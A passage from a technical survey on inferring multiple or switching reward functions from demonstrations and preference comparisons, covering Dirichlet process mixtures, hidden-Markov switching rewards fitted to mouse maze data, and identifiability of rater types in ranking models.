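with $N$ sampled policies and discount factor $\beta$. For $\beta=0.9$ and $N=10{,}000$ this is about 0.35, where values can reach 10.

Choi and Kim object that this approach does not group demonstrations with the same or similar rewards. When people fall into types, grouping helps because it lets us estimate one reward from several short records. If tastes vary smoothly instead, a separate reward for each person is more accurate.

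### Faster versions

Rajasekaran and colleagues use the seating rule within EM. For each demonstration, the algorithm computes responsibilities for the existing types and for one new type with a random reward. It then resamples the responsibilities in proportion to their size, which removes types that few demonstrations support. It refits each type's reward with a single gradient step, so each round requires solving one planning problem per type.

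They compared this with Choi and Kim's sampler on a small grid with three rewards and one demonstration of each. Over 100 runs, their method took an average of 7 iterations to find the correct number of types, and the sampler took 13. The work per iteration differs between the methods, so the gap in running time could be larger or smaller. With 25 aggressive and 25 evasive simulated drivers, their method created many types early on and settled on two in fewer than 20 iterations. EM with two types often put all 50 demonstrations into one type. This again suggests that spare types help the search.

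*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) turns the problem into a single optimization. It adds the term $\sum_k w_k\log w_k$ to the usual maximum-entropy objective, where $w_k$ is the weight of type $k$. The term is 0 for one type, −0.69 for two equally weighted types and −1.39 for four, so it favours few types. Arora and colleagues had watched workers sort onions at a real processing line. Some picked onions up to inspect them, and others rolled them along to see more of their surface, which was faster but less accurate. In simulation, one robot demonstrated both techniques and another learned from it. They report that their method learned more accurate rewards than two earlier methods, though one of the two learned behaviours could still be improved. Two techniques are too few to test how well the method recovers the number of types.

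The methods above assume that rewards are linear in known features. Bighashdel and colleagues drop that assumption and use a shared network that can add a type-specific part, or head, for each new type. At each visit to a demonstration, the algorithm creates a candidate head, computes the probability of each type from the seating rule and the person's choices, and samples a type from those probabilities. If it samples the candidate, the network keeps the new head. The algorithm removes heads that have no demonstrations left.

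On two 32×32 grids with rewards that depend on combinations of features, this method lost much less value than EM and Choi and Kim's sampler, but both used linear rewards that could not express the true ones. A comparison with the same network and a fixed number of heads is a better test of the seating rule. As the true number of types rose from one to six, versions fixed at two or five heads did worse whenever the number of heads didn't match the number of types, while the growing network was less sensitive to the number of types. The experiments did not include a fixed number chosen on held-out data, which is the realistic alternative.

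The concentration parameter $\alpha$ also mattered. With three true types and 48 demonstrations, values of 0.5 to 1 worked best. Smaller values gave fewer types and larger ones gave more, and both lowered the value achieved. But Rajasekaran and colleagues got similar results for any $\alpha$ between 3 and 10, perhaps because their demonstrations were easier to tell apart.

### Does the method find the right number?

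Several experiments have found too many types. In a driving simulator, Rajasekaran and colleagues generated 25 demonstrations of each of two styles and found five types, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. They argue that the ten demonstrations outside the two large types were inconsistent with the rest because of how the simulator generated them, and that setting them aside is a strength of the method. Setting them aside is reasonable if the analyst wants clean rewards for the two main styles, but the count of five would mislead someone who wanted to know how many styles there were.

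In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) reimplemented Choi and Kim's approach on a 10×10 grid with coloured objects. They used 20 demonstrations from two types, one drawn to red objects and one to blue, and set $\alpha=5$. The expected number of types under the prior alone was about 8.5, but after 500 sweeps through the data the sampler had found exactly two and assigned every demonstration correctly, so the data can override a poor prior. But when they stopped runs at 300 sweeps to compare settings, they got three or four types every time, with $\alpha$ anywhere from 1 to 10. A user who stopped there would not have known that the count was still wrong.

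Finding the right number of types does not guarantee finding the right types. Katupilla and Lakshminath report finding three types, the true number, in all their main runs, yet the agreement between the fitted and true groups was only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the riders who supposedly loved blue only avoided red and behaved much like another type that sought black objects.

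A model that groups people correctly may still get their rewards wrong. In the successful run with two types, the fitted weights were 1.36 away from the true weights after both were scaled to length one, while two unrelated sets of weights would be about 1.41 apart. Some of this error could arise because different rewards can explain the same behavior, but it is too large to treat the weights as a description of the types.

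The prior also causes overcounting. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with variance one to data from a single such distribution. They proved that the posterior probability of one cluster falls to zero as the amount of data grows. Their later work extends this result to many other mixtures when $\alpha$ is fixed.

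A similar calculation works for riders who all share one reward $r_0$. Compare the grouping that puts all $n$ riders together with the grouping that puts rider $i$ alone. By the seating rule, with rider $i$ as the last to arrive, the prior odds of the second grouping are $\alpha/(n-1)$. Let $x_i$ be her record, and $m(x_i)$ its probability averaged over rewards drawn from $G_0$. If $n$ is large, the other riders pin down the shared behaviour, and the posterior odds are about

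$$\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\cdot\frac{m(x_i)}{p(x_i\mid r_0)}.$$

Any of the $n$ riders could be the one who sits alone, so we add up these odds over all of them. The sum is about $\alpha$ times the average of the ratio $m/p$. Since record $x$ occurs with probability $p(x\mid r_0)$, that average is

$$\sum_x p(x\mid r_0)\,\frac{m(x)}{p(x\mid r_0)}=\sum_x m(x)=1.$$

The odds that one rider has a type of her own, against everyone sharing one, approach $\alpha$ as the number of riders grows. With $\alpha=1$, the probability of a single type therefore cannot stay above one half. Separate groups of two riders add $\alpha/2$ to the odds against a single type, groups of three add $\alpha/3$, and so on. This sum grows without limit, so the probability of a single type, which is the true answer, slowly goes to zero.

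For example, suppose that every rider turns left half the time, the analyst observes three mornings per rider, and her prior treats all left-turn probabilities as equally likely. The ratio is 2 for riders who took the same turn every morning and 2/3 for the others, which averages to 1. Some lopsided records always arise by chance, and the riders who have them look like small types. With 100 mornings each, a typical rider's ratio is only about 0.12, and rare records with much higher ratios keep the average at 1. The error is therefore likely to be milder in modest samples with long records.

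### Three replies

The extra types are mostly small, which suggests several remedies. One is to replace the Dirichlet process with a prior on a finite number of types. Suppose the analyst thinks one type and two types are equally likely and, if there are two, that every split of the population is equally likely. For $n$ riders, the prior odds that one rider forms a type alone and the rest share the other, against all of them sharing one type, are then $2/(n+3)$, or about 2 per cent for 100 riders. The Dirichlet process with $\alpha=1$ gives about even odds. The lower odds are more reasonable because a real second type would rarely be so small. Miller and Harrison developed this approach in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (2018), with samplers much like those for the Dirichlet process. If the assumed form of each type is right, the posterior generally settles on the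 true number of types.

In reward learning that form is never exactly right. If the riders of one type differ slightly, or respond to something that is not among the features, a large enough sample will lead the model to split them, whatever the prior. A finite prior corrects the Dirichlet process's tendency to add tiny types, but a population that varies smoothly has no true number of types to recover.

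Another remedy is to keep the Dirichlet process and merge types afterwards. The analyst drops types with very few members, moves their members to the type that fits them next best, and combines types whose policies are nearly the same. In the Mario data this would probably merge the two types that the enemy killers were split into. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, so she should state them and check whether changing them changes the number of types.

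The most cautious approach is to treat the types only as a summary of the data. The analyst reports how often each pair of people shared a type across the samples, and describes the large groups that appear in nearly all of them. In the driving simulator, the analyst would report two main styles, with 21 and 19 demonstrations, and ten demonstrations that fitted neither. This summary is useful for prediction and doesn't depend on the exact number of types. Heckman and Singer used their mass points in the same way.

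### When it is worth the cost

The sampler and EM need similar amounts of planning, so that doesn't settle the choice. With 20 demonstrations, two types and $\alpha=5$, Choi and Kim's sampler would solve about 3,100 planning problems in 500 sweeps, including those for the new types it proposes. Fitting one to five types by EM means fitting 15 rewards, which takes 3,750 planning problems with five rounds from a clustering start and 50 gradient steps per refit. Neither figure includes the repeated runs that both methods need. A neural reward is a reason to prefer EM or a growing network, because sampling converges slowly when there are many parameters, as Bighashdel and colleagues point out.

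Fixing the number of types is usually better when only a few numbers are plausible and the analyst can compare them on held-out demonstrators. This approach is simpler to check, and a wrong number leads to worse predictions instead of being hidden by the choice of $\alpha$. A Dirichlet process is more useful when new demonstrators keep arriving and some may want things that no earlier demonstrator wanted, or when each demonstrator's record is short and the analyst needs to know how certain the grouping is. It is also a sensible way to initialize EM, since creating and dropping types seems to prevent much of the merging that gets EM stuck at a poor solution when the number is fixed.

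An analyst who does use it should run several chains from different starting points until they agree on the grouping as well as the number of types. She should repeat the fit with several values of $\alpha$ and report the number of types expected under each before seeing the data. If the posterior number simply follows the prior number, the demonstrations provide little information about how many types there are. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest estimating $\alpha$ along with everything else, which would remove one arbitrary choice. She should also check any computing shortcuts. When Katupilla and Lakshminath split their sampler across 16 processes, it reported 16 to 18 types where there were two, because the program did not match the same type across processes.

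The seating rule can also group raters, with the Bradley–Terry formula in place of planning. The types' shares matter most when records are short, as they did for the riders, and here the seating rule sets those shares. Suppose a rater has made three comparisons, and one type makes each of her choices 73 per cent likely while another makes each 50 per cent likely. Her three choices together are then about three times as likely under the first type. But if the first type has 10 members and the second has 90, the seating rule gives the second nine times as much weight, so the sampler will usually assign her to the second.

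## When one demonstrator's reward changes over time

The methods described so far assign one type to each demonstrator or to each demonstration. Some recent work, such as *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still assumes that each trajectory follows the optimal policy for a single reward. This assumption fails when an animal forages and then rests, or when a driver heading to work turns back for a forgotten laptop.

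Suppose a mouse lives in a maze with water deep inside and its nest at the entrance. When it is thirsty, it moves inward on 80 per cent of its steps. When it wants to go home, it moves inward on 20 per cent. In one record it takes ten steps inward and then ten outward. Under either reward, this record has probability $0.8^{10}\times0.2^{10}$. The record would be 87 times as probable under a type that moved at random, so a mixture model would tend to add a random type, although the mouse always had a goal. If the mouse was thirsty for the first ten steps and wanted to go home for the rest, the record is about a million times as probable as under either reward alone. The analyst therefore has to assign a type to each stretch of behaviour and find where each stretch begins and ends.

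### A hidden chain of rewards

The usual solution is a hidden Markov model. At each step $t$ the demonstrator has an unobserved label $z_t$, the index of the reward she is acting on. The first label is $k$ with probability $w_k$, and after each step label $j$ gives way to label $k$ with probability $M_{jk}$. She chooses soft-optimally under the current label's reward. Leaving out the state transition probabilities, as before, her record has probability

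$$L=\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T}w_{z_1}\pi_{z_1}(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}M_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If labels never change, the likelihood reduces to the earlier mixture likelihood. If the next label has distribution $w$ regardless of the current one, the model draws a new type independently for each choice. Other transition matrices can give cases between these two.

With two labels and 500 steps the sum has $2^{500}$ terms, but EM needs only two passes through the record. The forward pass computes $f_t(k)$, the probability of the choices up to step $t$ together with label $k$ at that step. The backward pass computes $b_t(k)$, the probability of all later choices given label $k$ at step $t$:

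$$f_t(k)=\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_jf_{t-1}(j)M_{jk},\qquad b_t(k)=\sum_jM_{kj}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,b_{t+1}(j),$$

starting from $f_1(k)=w_k\pi_k(a_1\mid s_1)$ and $b_T(k)=1$. The product $f_t(k)b_t(k)$, rescaled to sum to one over the labels, is the responsibility of label $k$ for step $t$.

Suppose the mouse moves inward twice and then outward twice. The analyst starts from the correct values of 80 and 20 per cent, gives the two labels equal odds at the first step, and guesses that each label persists with probability 0.9.

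| Step | Forward, thirst | Forward, home | Backward, thirst | Backward, home | Probability of thirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.105 | 0.77 |
| In | 0.296 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.538 | 0.69 |
| Out | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.31 |
| Out | 0.011 | 0.035 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |

By itself, the outward move at the third step gives thirst a probability of 0.2. The chain raises this to 0.31 because the mouse was probably thirsty a moment earlier. If the mouse had instead gone inward at the fourth and fifth steps, the probability of thirst at the third would have been 0.87, and the model would have treated the outward move as a slip.

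To update the transition matrix, the analyst computes the probability of each pair of labels at neighbouring steps, which is proportional to $f_t(j)\,M_{jk}\,\pi_k(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,b_{t+1}(k)$, and sums these over the record. The expected number of moves is 1.19 from thirst to thirst and 0.58 from thirst to home, so the new probability that thirst persists is $1.19/1.77\approx0.67$. The probability that the wish to go home persists rises to 0.97. She then refits each label's reward, weighting every step by its responsibility. If the rewards can produce any probability of moving inward, its new probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Four steps are far too few to trust these numbers, and in practice EM sums the same quantities over many records.

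The model also constrains the distribution of stretch lengths. If a label persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9, stretches average ten steps, but the most common length is one step. A mouse that has been thirsty for fifty steps is no more likely to stop being thirsty at the next step than one that has just become thirsty.

### When a switch can happen

Researchers make different assumptions about when switches happen. Michini and How (2012) use a Bayesian method that splits a demonstration into pieces and explains each piece by a subgoal, a place the demonstrator is trying to reach. Its prior over subgoal labels is the Chinese restaurant process, applied to single steps. This prior ignores the order of the steps, so a switch can happen anywhere and a label has no tendency to persist from one step to the next. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse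 Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, object that such models often create redundant labels and switch rapidly among them.

Surana and Srivastava's 2014 method also leaves the number of labels open, but it models the labels as a Markov chain and gives extra prior probability to keeping the current label. Switches can happen at any step but are rare under the prior. Zhu and colleagues think the computation could be intractable even for moderately sized problems.

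Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) let the chance of switching rewards depend on where the demonstrator is. For example, a driver on the way to work can become more likely to want fuel as she nears a petrol station. Each reward is "locally consistent", meaning it governs one segment of the path. Their method uses EM and avoids the heavy sampling, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it works only in environments where planning reduces to linear equations.

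Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, do without labels. Their reward is a weighted sum of a few maps, each of which assigns a reward $u_k(s)$ to every place, and the weights drift:

$$r_t(s)=\sum_kg_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad g_{k,t}=g_{k,t-1}+\epsilon_{k,t},$$

where $\epsilon_{k,t}$ is a small normal step. The reward changes a little at every moment and never jumps. They applied this to mice that roamed a labyrinth of 127 nodes in the dark for seven hours. One group of ten mice was short of water and could drink at one end of the maze. Two maps sufficed for this group, one that rewarded the water port and one that rewarded home, and home became the more rewarding place after about six seconds. The model predicted held-out trajectories much better than methods with a fixed reward. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for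 Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) likewise recovers reward weights that vary over time.

Ashwood and colleagues fit a single series of weights to all the trajectories, so in the model every mouse's motivation changes at the same time. They therefore used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories, although each mouse had completed over a hundred. Sharing the weights also makes their smoothness hard to interpret, because the weights would change gradually even if every mouse switched abruptly from water to home, as long as the mice switched at different moments.

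### Hierarchical inverse Q-learning

Zhu and colleagues use the hidden Markov model with a fixed number of labels, a transition matrix that does not depend on location, and a faster way to refit the rewards. They assign each step at random to a label's dataset, with probability equal to that label's responsibility for the step. Within each dataset, the logarithms of the action frequencies give the differences between the values of the actions in each state. Subtracting the discounted future values leaves a small set of linear equations for the rewards. The method can solve these while it updates the values, so it does not need to plan again at every gradient step. A second version needs no model of the environment. The fitted reward is one of many that explain the same policy.

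They first compared their switching model with the drifting model on a simulated 5×5 grid. The agent set out for a goal, and each time it hit a barrier it had a 30 per cent chance of changing its policy, for example by giving up and returning to the start. The switching model predicted the behaviour better and tracked more closely when the agent gave up. But the researchers had built abrupt switches into the simulation, so the test favoured their model. The switching model also beat the drifting one when each had only a single fixed reward, so some of its advantage came from the refit. With the best smoothness setting, the drifting model recovered the goal-seeking policy with about half the error of the switching model (2.97 against 5.58), though it recovered the other policy poorly.

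The labyrinth data give more relevant evidence. On the trajectories Ashwood and colleagues had selected, adding labels improved the switching model's predictions a good deal, while adding maps barely improved the drifting model's. Two labels gave the best BIC. In the mice short of water, the first label corresponded to going straight to the port and the second to returning to the entrance, and the mice switched from the first to the second more often than the reverse. Mice with enough water also had two labels, one for wandering in the maze and one for returning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function may describe natural changes of purpose better than a smooth one. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they ran that method from ten random starts and kept the run that scored best on the test set.

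Their third dataset has 64 sessions from nine mice choosing between two water spouts. Only one spout paid out, and the rewarded side changed once a mouse was choosing well. The state consisted of the last three choices and their outcomes. Zhu and colleagues chose three labels:

| Label | Behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Repeats a choice that paid, changes after one that did not | 86% |
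| Disengaged | Repeats a choice that paid, chooses at random after one that did not | 64% |
| Exploration | Changes sides whatever happened last time | 56% |

The exploration label appeared mainly just after the rewarded side had changed and lasted only a few trials. The researchers fitted all the mice together, then started each mouse's separate fit from the result, so that a label meant the same thing for every animal. This suggests a way to model both differences between people and changes within one person. People could share a set of labels but differ in how often they move between them, and an analyst could then look for types of person among their transition matrices.

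### Adding memory

A transition matrix that depends only on the current label can't account for earlier events. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a switch also depend on the animal's place, as in the method of Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, and let the reward under each label depend on the animal's recent places as well as its present one.

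They tested it on 238 stretches of the labyrinth data, each 500 steps long, instead of the short selected trajectories. Each addition improved the predictions. The best fit had three labels, which they named water, home and explore. In an example trajectory, the simpler models switched labels rapidly and often marked the mouse as seeking water when it never reached the port. The full model had fewer and longer stretches, and its water stretches ended near visits to the port. Remembering three or four places improved the predictions further. However, the method treats each sequence of recent places as a separate state, so remembering even two places increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129.

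In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) replace the chain with a small recurrent neural network that reads the record step by step and outputs a probability for each label. They tested it on a grid where frustration built up, with the chance of giving up rising from 15 per cent at the first barrier to 30 per cent at the second and 45 per cent at the third. The network predicted best, but hierarchical inverse Q-learning was close behind, with errors of 2.51 and 6.12 on the two policies against the network's 2.40 and 5.60. A model with a single reward had the smallest error on the goal-seeking policy, 2.06, although the paper claims the network was best on both.

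On the labyrinth data, Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, against −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. This comparison needs caution because Sheng's network reads the current action before it assigns the label. If the demonstrator always turns left under one label and right under the other, the network can assign the label that matches each turn. Left and right then each get a probability of one, although the two probabilities should add up to one. In the labyrinth, a penalty on rapid switching limits this effect, but the other experiments had no such penalty. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, the log-likelihood kept rising, from −2.52 with one label to −0.82 with six, and Sheng and colleagues settled on four because further labels had no clear meaning.

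Islam's method divides each record into segments, then learns policies for them. On one tutoring dataset and three clinical datasets, it predicted decisions better than methods that don't segment the records and other hierarchical methods.

### One fixed reward and a missing variable

A fixed reward that depends on something the analyst did not record could also explain all these results. For example, a mouse that seeks water and then goes home may have one reward that depends on its thirst. Rajasekaran and colleagues similarly note that separate clusters of whole demonstrations may be a sign of a missing feature that would explain all the behaviour together.

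Formally, any switching reward is a fixed reward on a larger state. If the analyst defines the state as the pair $(s,z)$ and the reward as $r_z(s,a)$, nothing switches any more except the state. The two descriptions differ in how the animal plans. A mouse that treats thirst as part of its situation values an action at

$$Q(s,z,a)=r_z(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{z'}M_{zz'}V(s',z'),$$

which takes into account that its thirst will change. The switching models use $V(s',z)$ in place of the inner sum, as if the present label would last forever. Ashwood and colleagues make the same simplification with the present weights. Zhu and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.99 in the labyrinth, which gives a planning horizon of about 100 steps, for trajectories of only about 20 steps in which thirst usually gave way to the wish to go home. If real mice look ahead to that change, the fitted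 rewards will be wrong even when the labels are right.

The experimenters knew of one missing variable in the labyrinth, the time since the mouse last drank. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave, even if it wanted water as much as before. Judged by location alone, its departure looks like a switch from seeking water to exploring. Ke and colleagues found that, under the explore label, leaving the port was worth 1.0 and staying 0.4, which they attribute to the 90-second rule. Giving the model a little memory removed many of the apparent switches, which partly supports the objection. But the only single-reward model they tested had no memory, so their results do not show whether one reward with memory would predict as well as three labels.

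In the spout experiment, the missing variable could be what the mouse believes. All nine mice were short of water and may have wanted nothing else throughout. A mouse that keeps a rough count of trials can predict when the rewarded side will change better than it could from its last three outcomes alone, and a mouse that has stopped paying attention behaves differently even if it wants the same thing. Likewise, Sheng and colleagues label the phases of the robot data approach, grasp, carry and idle, but an operator who wants a cup on a shelf has one goal, and the next action depends on whether the gripper is holding the cup. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient aggressively and then cautiously may have seen an improvement that is missing from the hospital record.

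The distinction hardly matters for predicting the next action unless conditions change. If the experimenters put water at the entrance, a mouse with one reward that depends on thirst would rarely need to go deep into the maze. Under a chain with fixed transition probabilities, the mouse would keep becoming thirsty at the same rate, however much it drank.

### Data that would separate the two

The obvious step is to measure the suspected variable. In the labyrinth, the analyst could add the time since the last drink to the state and refit the model with one label and with several. If the extra labels stop improving held-out predictions, the variable explains the switching. If they still help, some other variable may be missing, so this test can support a fixed reward more firmly than it can reject one. When the demonstrators are people, the analyst can often ask them. A driver can report that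 she turned back for a laptop, and a short survey of trip purposes might settle the question even when thousands of logged turns could not.

Experiments give stronger evidence because they change the variable directly. The experimenters could let some mice drink before entering the maze. If thirst drives the switching, those mice should head home sooner. The port's 90-second limit already provides a natural version of this test, since some visits yield water and others do not. Mice should turn homeward more often after a successful visit if drinking causes the switch, and equally often after both kinds of visit if the labels change independently of drinking. The analyst would have to allow for what a mouse learns from a dry port, since it may wait nearby for the water to return.

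The timing of switches is also informative. Under a fixed transition matrix, the chance of a switch stays the same however long a stretch has lasted. Hunger, fatigue and frustration build up, so the chance should change. Telling these two cases apart requires the full sequence of events. In the frustration grid, 33 per cent of agents would still be pursuing the goal after three barriers, almost the same as the 34 per cent expected with a constant 30 per cent chance of giving up at each barrier. The difference is clear at the first barrier, where 15 per cent give up under the frustration rule and 30 per cent under the constant one.

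A mouse that is not yet thirsty but expects to be may drink as it passes the water port, whereas a mouse that acts only on its current reward label would walk past. Drinking early would therefore be evidence that the mouse's reward stays the same and that thirst is part of the state it plans for, unless the mouse has formed a habit.

Brain recordings can help check rewards inferred from behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour and compared them with measured dopamine, a chemical signal that carries information about reward. The average inferred and measured rewards had a correlation of about 0.3, which is too weak to validate a particular reward, and the study did not compare switching with fixed rewards. But an analyst with such recordings could test whether the dopamine signal at the same place,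 after the same recent history, changes when the inferred label does.

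## What comparisons can reveal about types of rater

A mouse in a maze provides thousands of moves, but a rater may compare only one pair of responses, anonymously. Suppose that half the raters rank three responses a over b over c, the other half rank them c over b over a, and each rater compares one pair. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. No amount of such data can distinguish the two populations.

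Now suppose each rater sees all three responses and picks the best. Nobody in the first population picks b, but a third of the second population does. Ten answers would almost always be enough to tell the two populations apart, since the chance that ten raters from the second population all avoid b is under 2 per cent.

The third response helps because a rater who picks b shows that she prefers b to both a and c. Two comparisons linked to the same rater, a against b and b against c, would reveal as much if raters never made mistakes. A developer who collects rankings and then splits them into anonymous pairs discards this information.

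Pairs and best-of-three choices together give the share of every ranking of three responses. Whenever b beats c, either b is the best of the three or a is above it, so

$$P(a\succ b\succ c)=P(b\succ c)-P(b\text{ is best}).$$

This is 0.5 in the first population and 1/6 in the second.

### How many responses a mixture needs

Real raters are noisy, so the analyst has to estimate each type's rewards as well as its share. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The rater picks her favourite by soft-optimal choice, sets it aside, and picks again from the rest:

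$$P(a\succ b\succ c)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}+e^{r(c)}}\cdot\frac{e^{r(b)}}{e^{r(b)}+e^{r(c)}}.$$

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, consider raters of $k$ types who each rank the same $m$ responses. They prove that the types are not identified if $m\le 2k-1$, and that two types are identified if $m\ge4$. With six or more responses, up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2\rfloor!$ types are generically identified, which allows two types with six responses, six with eight and 24 with ten.

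Even unlimited full rankings of three responses, a, b and c, are not enough to identify two types of rater. Suppose that in one population, 70 per cent of raters put a first with probability 0.4, and b and c first with probability 0.3 each. The other 30 per cent put a first with probability 0.8, and b and c first with probability 0.1 each. In a second population, 20 per cent of raters put a first with probability 0.2, and b and c first with probability 0.4 each. The other 80 per cent put a first with probability 0.6, and b and c first with probability 0.2 each. In both populations, a comes first in 52 per cent of rankings, second in 29.3 per cent and last in 18.7 per cent, and b and c are equally likely to appear in either order. The rankings are therefore distributed identically, although everyone in the first population likes a best and a fifth of the second likes it least.

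The proof constructs such examples for any number of types. If raters are indifferent among all responses but one, only the position of that response in their rankings is informative, and it can take at most $2k-1$ values. The position probabilities of any $2k$ such types are therefore linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Zhao and colleagues find weights for this sum that are half positive and half negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different populations of $k$ types with the same distribution of rankings.

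For two types and four responses, they show that no such weights exist, because they would require a polynomial of degree three or less to have four different roots. The generic result relies on Kruskal's condition, which is also why three choices per rider were enough.

Some analysts have fitted more types than the limit allows. Zhao and colleagues point to a 2008 study that fitted four types to ballots from an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Identifying four types requires at least eight candidates, so a quite different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well. Nobody has shown that one does, but the study gave no reason to rule it out.

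Few raters will rank eight long answers. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that any of the following can identify two types on a list of at least four responses:

- each rater's top three, in order;
- the top two, in order, from some raters and pairs from others;
- best choices from sets of two, three and four;
- rankings of four.

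For some populations, pairs and best-of-three choices are not enough, because the example above can be embedded in a longer list. Zhao and Xia estimate the types by matching the model's predicted shares to the observed ones. They prove that this method converges to the correct types and report that it is much faster than EM on large datasets. Both papers measure error against known parameters, which requires simulated raters.

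### Correlated rewards without types

An analyst can avoid counting types by assuming that raters' rewards vary smoothly. In the correlated probit model, the rewards of $n$ responses to a random rater follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, and the rater picks the response with the highest reward. The covariances describe how the rewards of different responses vary together across raters. If the people who like response $a$ also dislike response $c$, a rater's opinion of $a$ helps predict her opinion of $c$.

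Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ produce the same pairwise win rates. This holds even when the scale and origin of the rewards are fixed and $\Sigma$ is otherwise of full rank. For example, when all the means are equal, each response wins half of its comparisons, whatever the covariances. In general, each win rate determines only the ratio of the average gap between two responses' rewards to the standard deviation of that gap, so adjusting the standard deviations can compensate for a slight shift in the means.

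Their positive theorem is that $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can be identified from the share of raters who give each ranking of every three responses. For three responses, only differences in reward matter, so the population can be pictured as a cloud of points in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair, cut the plane into six wedges, each holding the raters with one ranking. After the cloud is stretched to be round, each pair's win rate gives the distance from its line to the centre. The share of raters in a wedge then gives the angle between two lines, and the distances and angles together determine how much the cloud was stretched. With more responses, the analyst does this for each triple and uses the pairs that triples have in common to put them all on one scale.

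The paper's main claim is that best-of-three choices suffice, but the proof also uses the pairwise win rates. With three responses, the win rates are necessary because best-of-three shares provide only two independent numbers and the model has four unknowns.

The number of rankings required grows roughly with $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of responses, and this rate is close to the best possible. The guarantee also includes a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any triple. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed 1/6, this factor is at least $4.7\times10^{18}$, which makes the bound too large to use for planning a study, though it is still useful for the rate of growth.

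Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then gave models a person's ranking of four items and had them predict a choice between two others. On simulated raters with strong correlations and equal average rewards, the probit model trained on three-way choices was right 79 per cent of the time, and the one trained on pairs did no better than chance. The gains were smaller on real preferences for sushi, films and jokes, where the three-way probit beat the pairwise one by up to 5 percentage points. A plain logit, which ignores correlations, usually did as well as the three-way probit. Even on the sushi data where every person ranked every item, the logit scored 66 per cent and the three-way probit 68. Average popularity explained most choices in these datasets.

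The correlations mattered more for choosing what to offer. If a restaurant can serve only two kinds of sushi, the logit recommends fatty tuna and tuna, which please much the same people. The three-way probit recommends sea urchin and tuna, because sea urchin is divisive and the people who love it tend not to love tuna. More of the test diners found a favourite on the probit's menu.

### Types who weigh features differently

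The results so far apply to a fixed list of items, such as candidates or types of sushi. Most chatbot responses appear in a dataset only once, so the analyst has to describe them by their features and learn how raters weigh those features. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) study this case in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their model, each rater has a vector of weights $\beta$, drawn from an unknown distribution $f$, and answers once.

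One pair per rater cannot identify $f$. If half the raters have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$, every pair splits evenly, whatever $\beta$ is. More can be said about what pairs leave out. For a pair whose features differ by $x$, write $u=\beta\cdot x$. Expanding the logistic curve around zero gives a win rate of

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14\mathbb{E}[u]-\tfrac1{48}\mathbb{E}[u^3]+\dots$$

Only odd powers appear because the curve is symmetric about one half, so comparisons of many pairs contain information about the average weights but none about their variance. The average could not be recovered in the earlier impossibility results because those allowed any reward, whereas a linear reward links different pairs.

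Now add a third option. If two responses have the same features and the third differs from them by $x$, the third wins with probability $\mathbb{E}[\Lambda(u-\log2)]$, which expands to

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac29\mathbb{E}[u]+\tfrac1{27}\mathbb{E}[u^2]-\tfrac1{81}\mathbb{E}[u^3]+\dots$$

The shift by $\log 2$ moves the curve off its point of symmetry, so every power of $x$ appears in the expansion, and one can recover all the moments of $f$ by varying $x$. For example, if there is one feature and half the raters give it a weight of $+3$ and half $-3$, a response with one more unit of the feature than its rival wins 50 per cent of pairs, as it would if every rater were indifferent. Against two such rivals it wins 47 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if every rater were indifferent.

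Chidambaram and colleagues restate the general theorem, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. It identifies $f$ from one choice per rater under four conditions:

- The choice set has at least three options.
- The moments of $f$ do not grow too fast, which is true for any finite number of types.
- The features can take any values in some region around zero.
- A rater's weights are independent of the responses she sees.

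The last condition holds when a developer assigns prompts at random. It is doubtful when people write their own questions, as on Chatbot Arena, because what someone asks about is probably related to what she wants.

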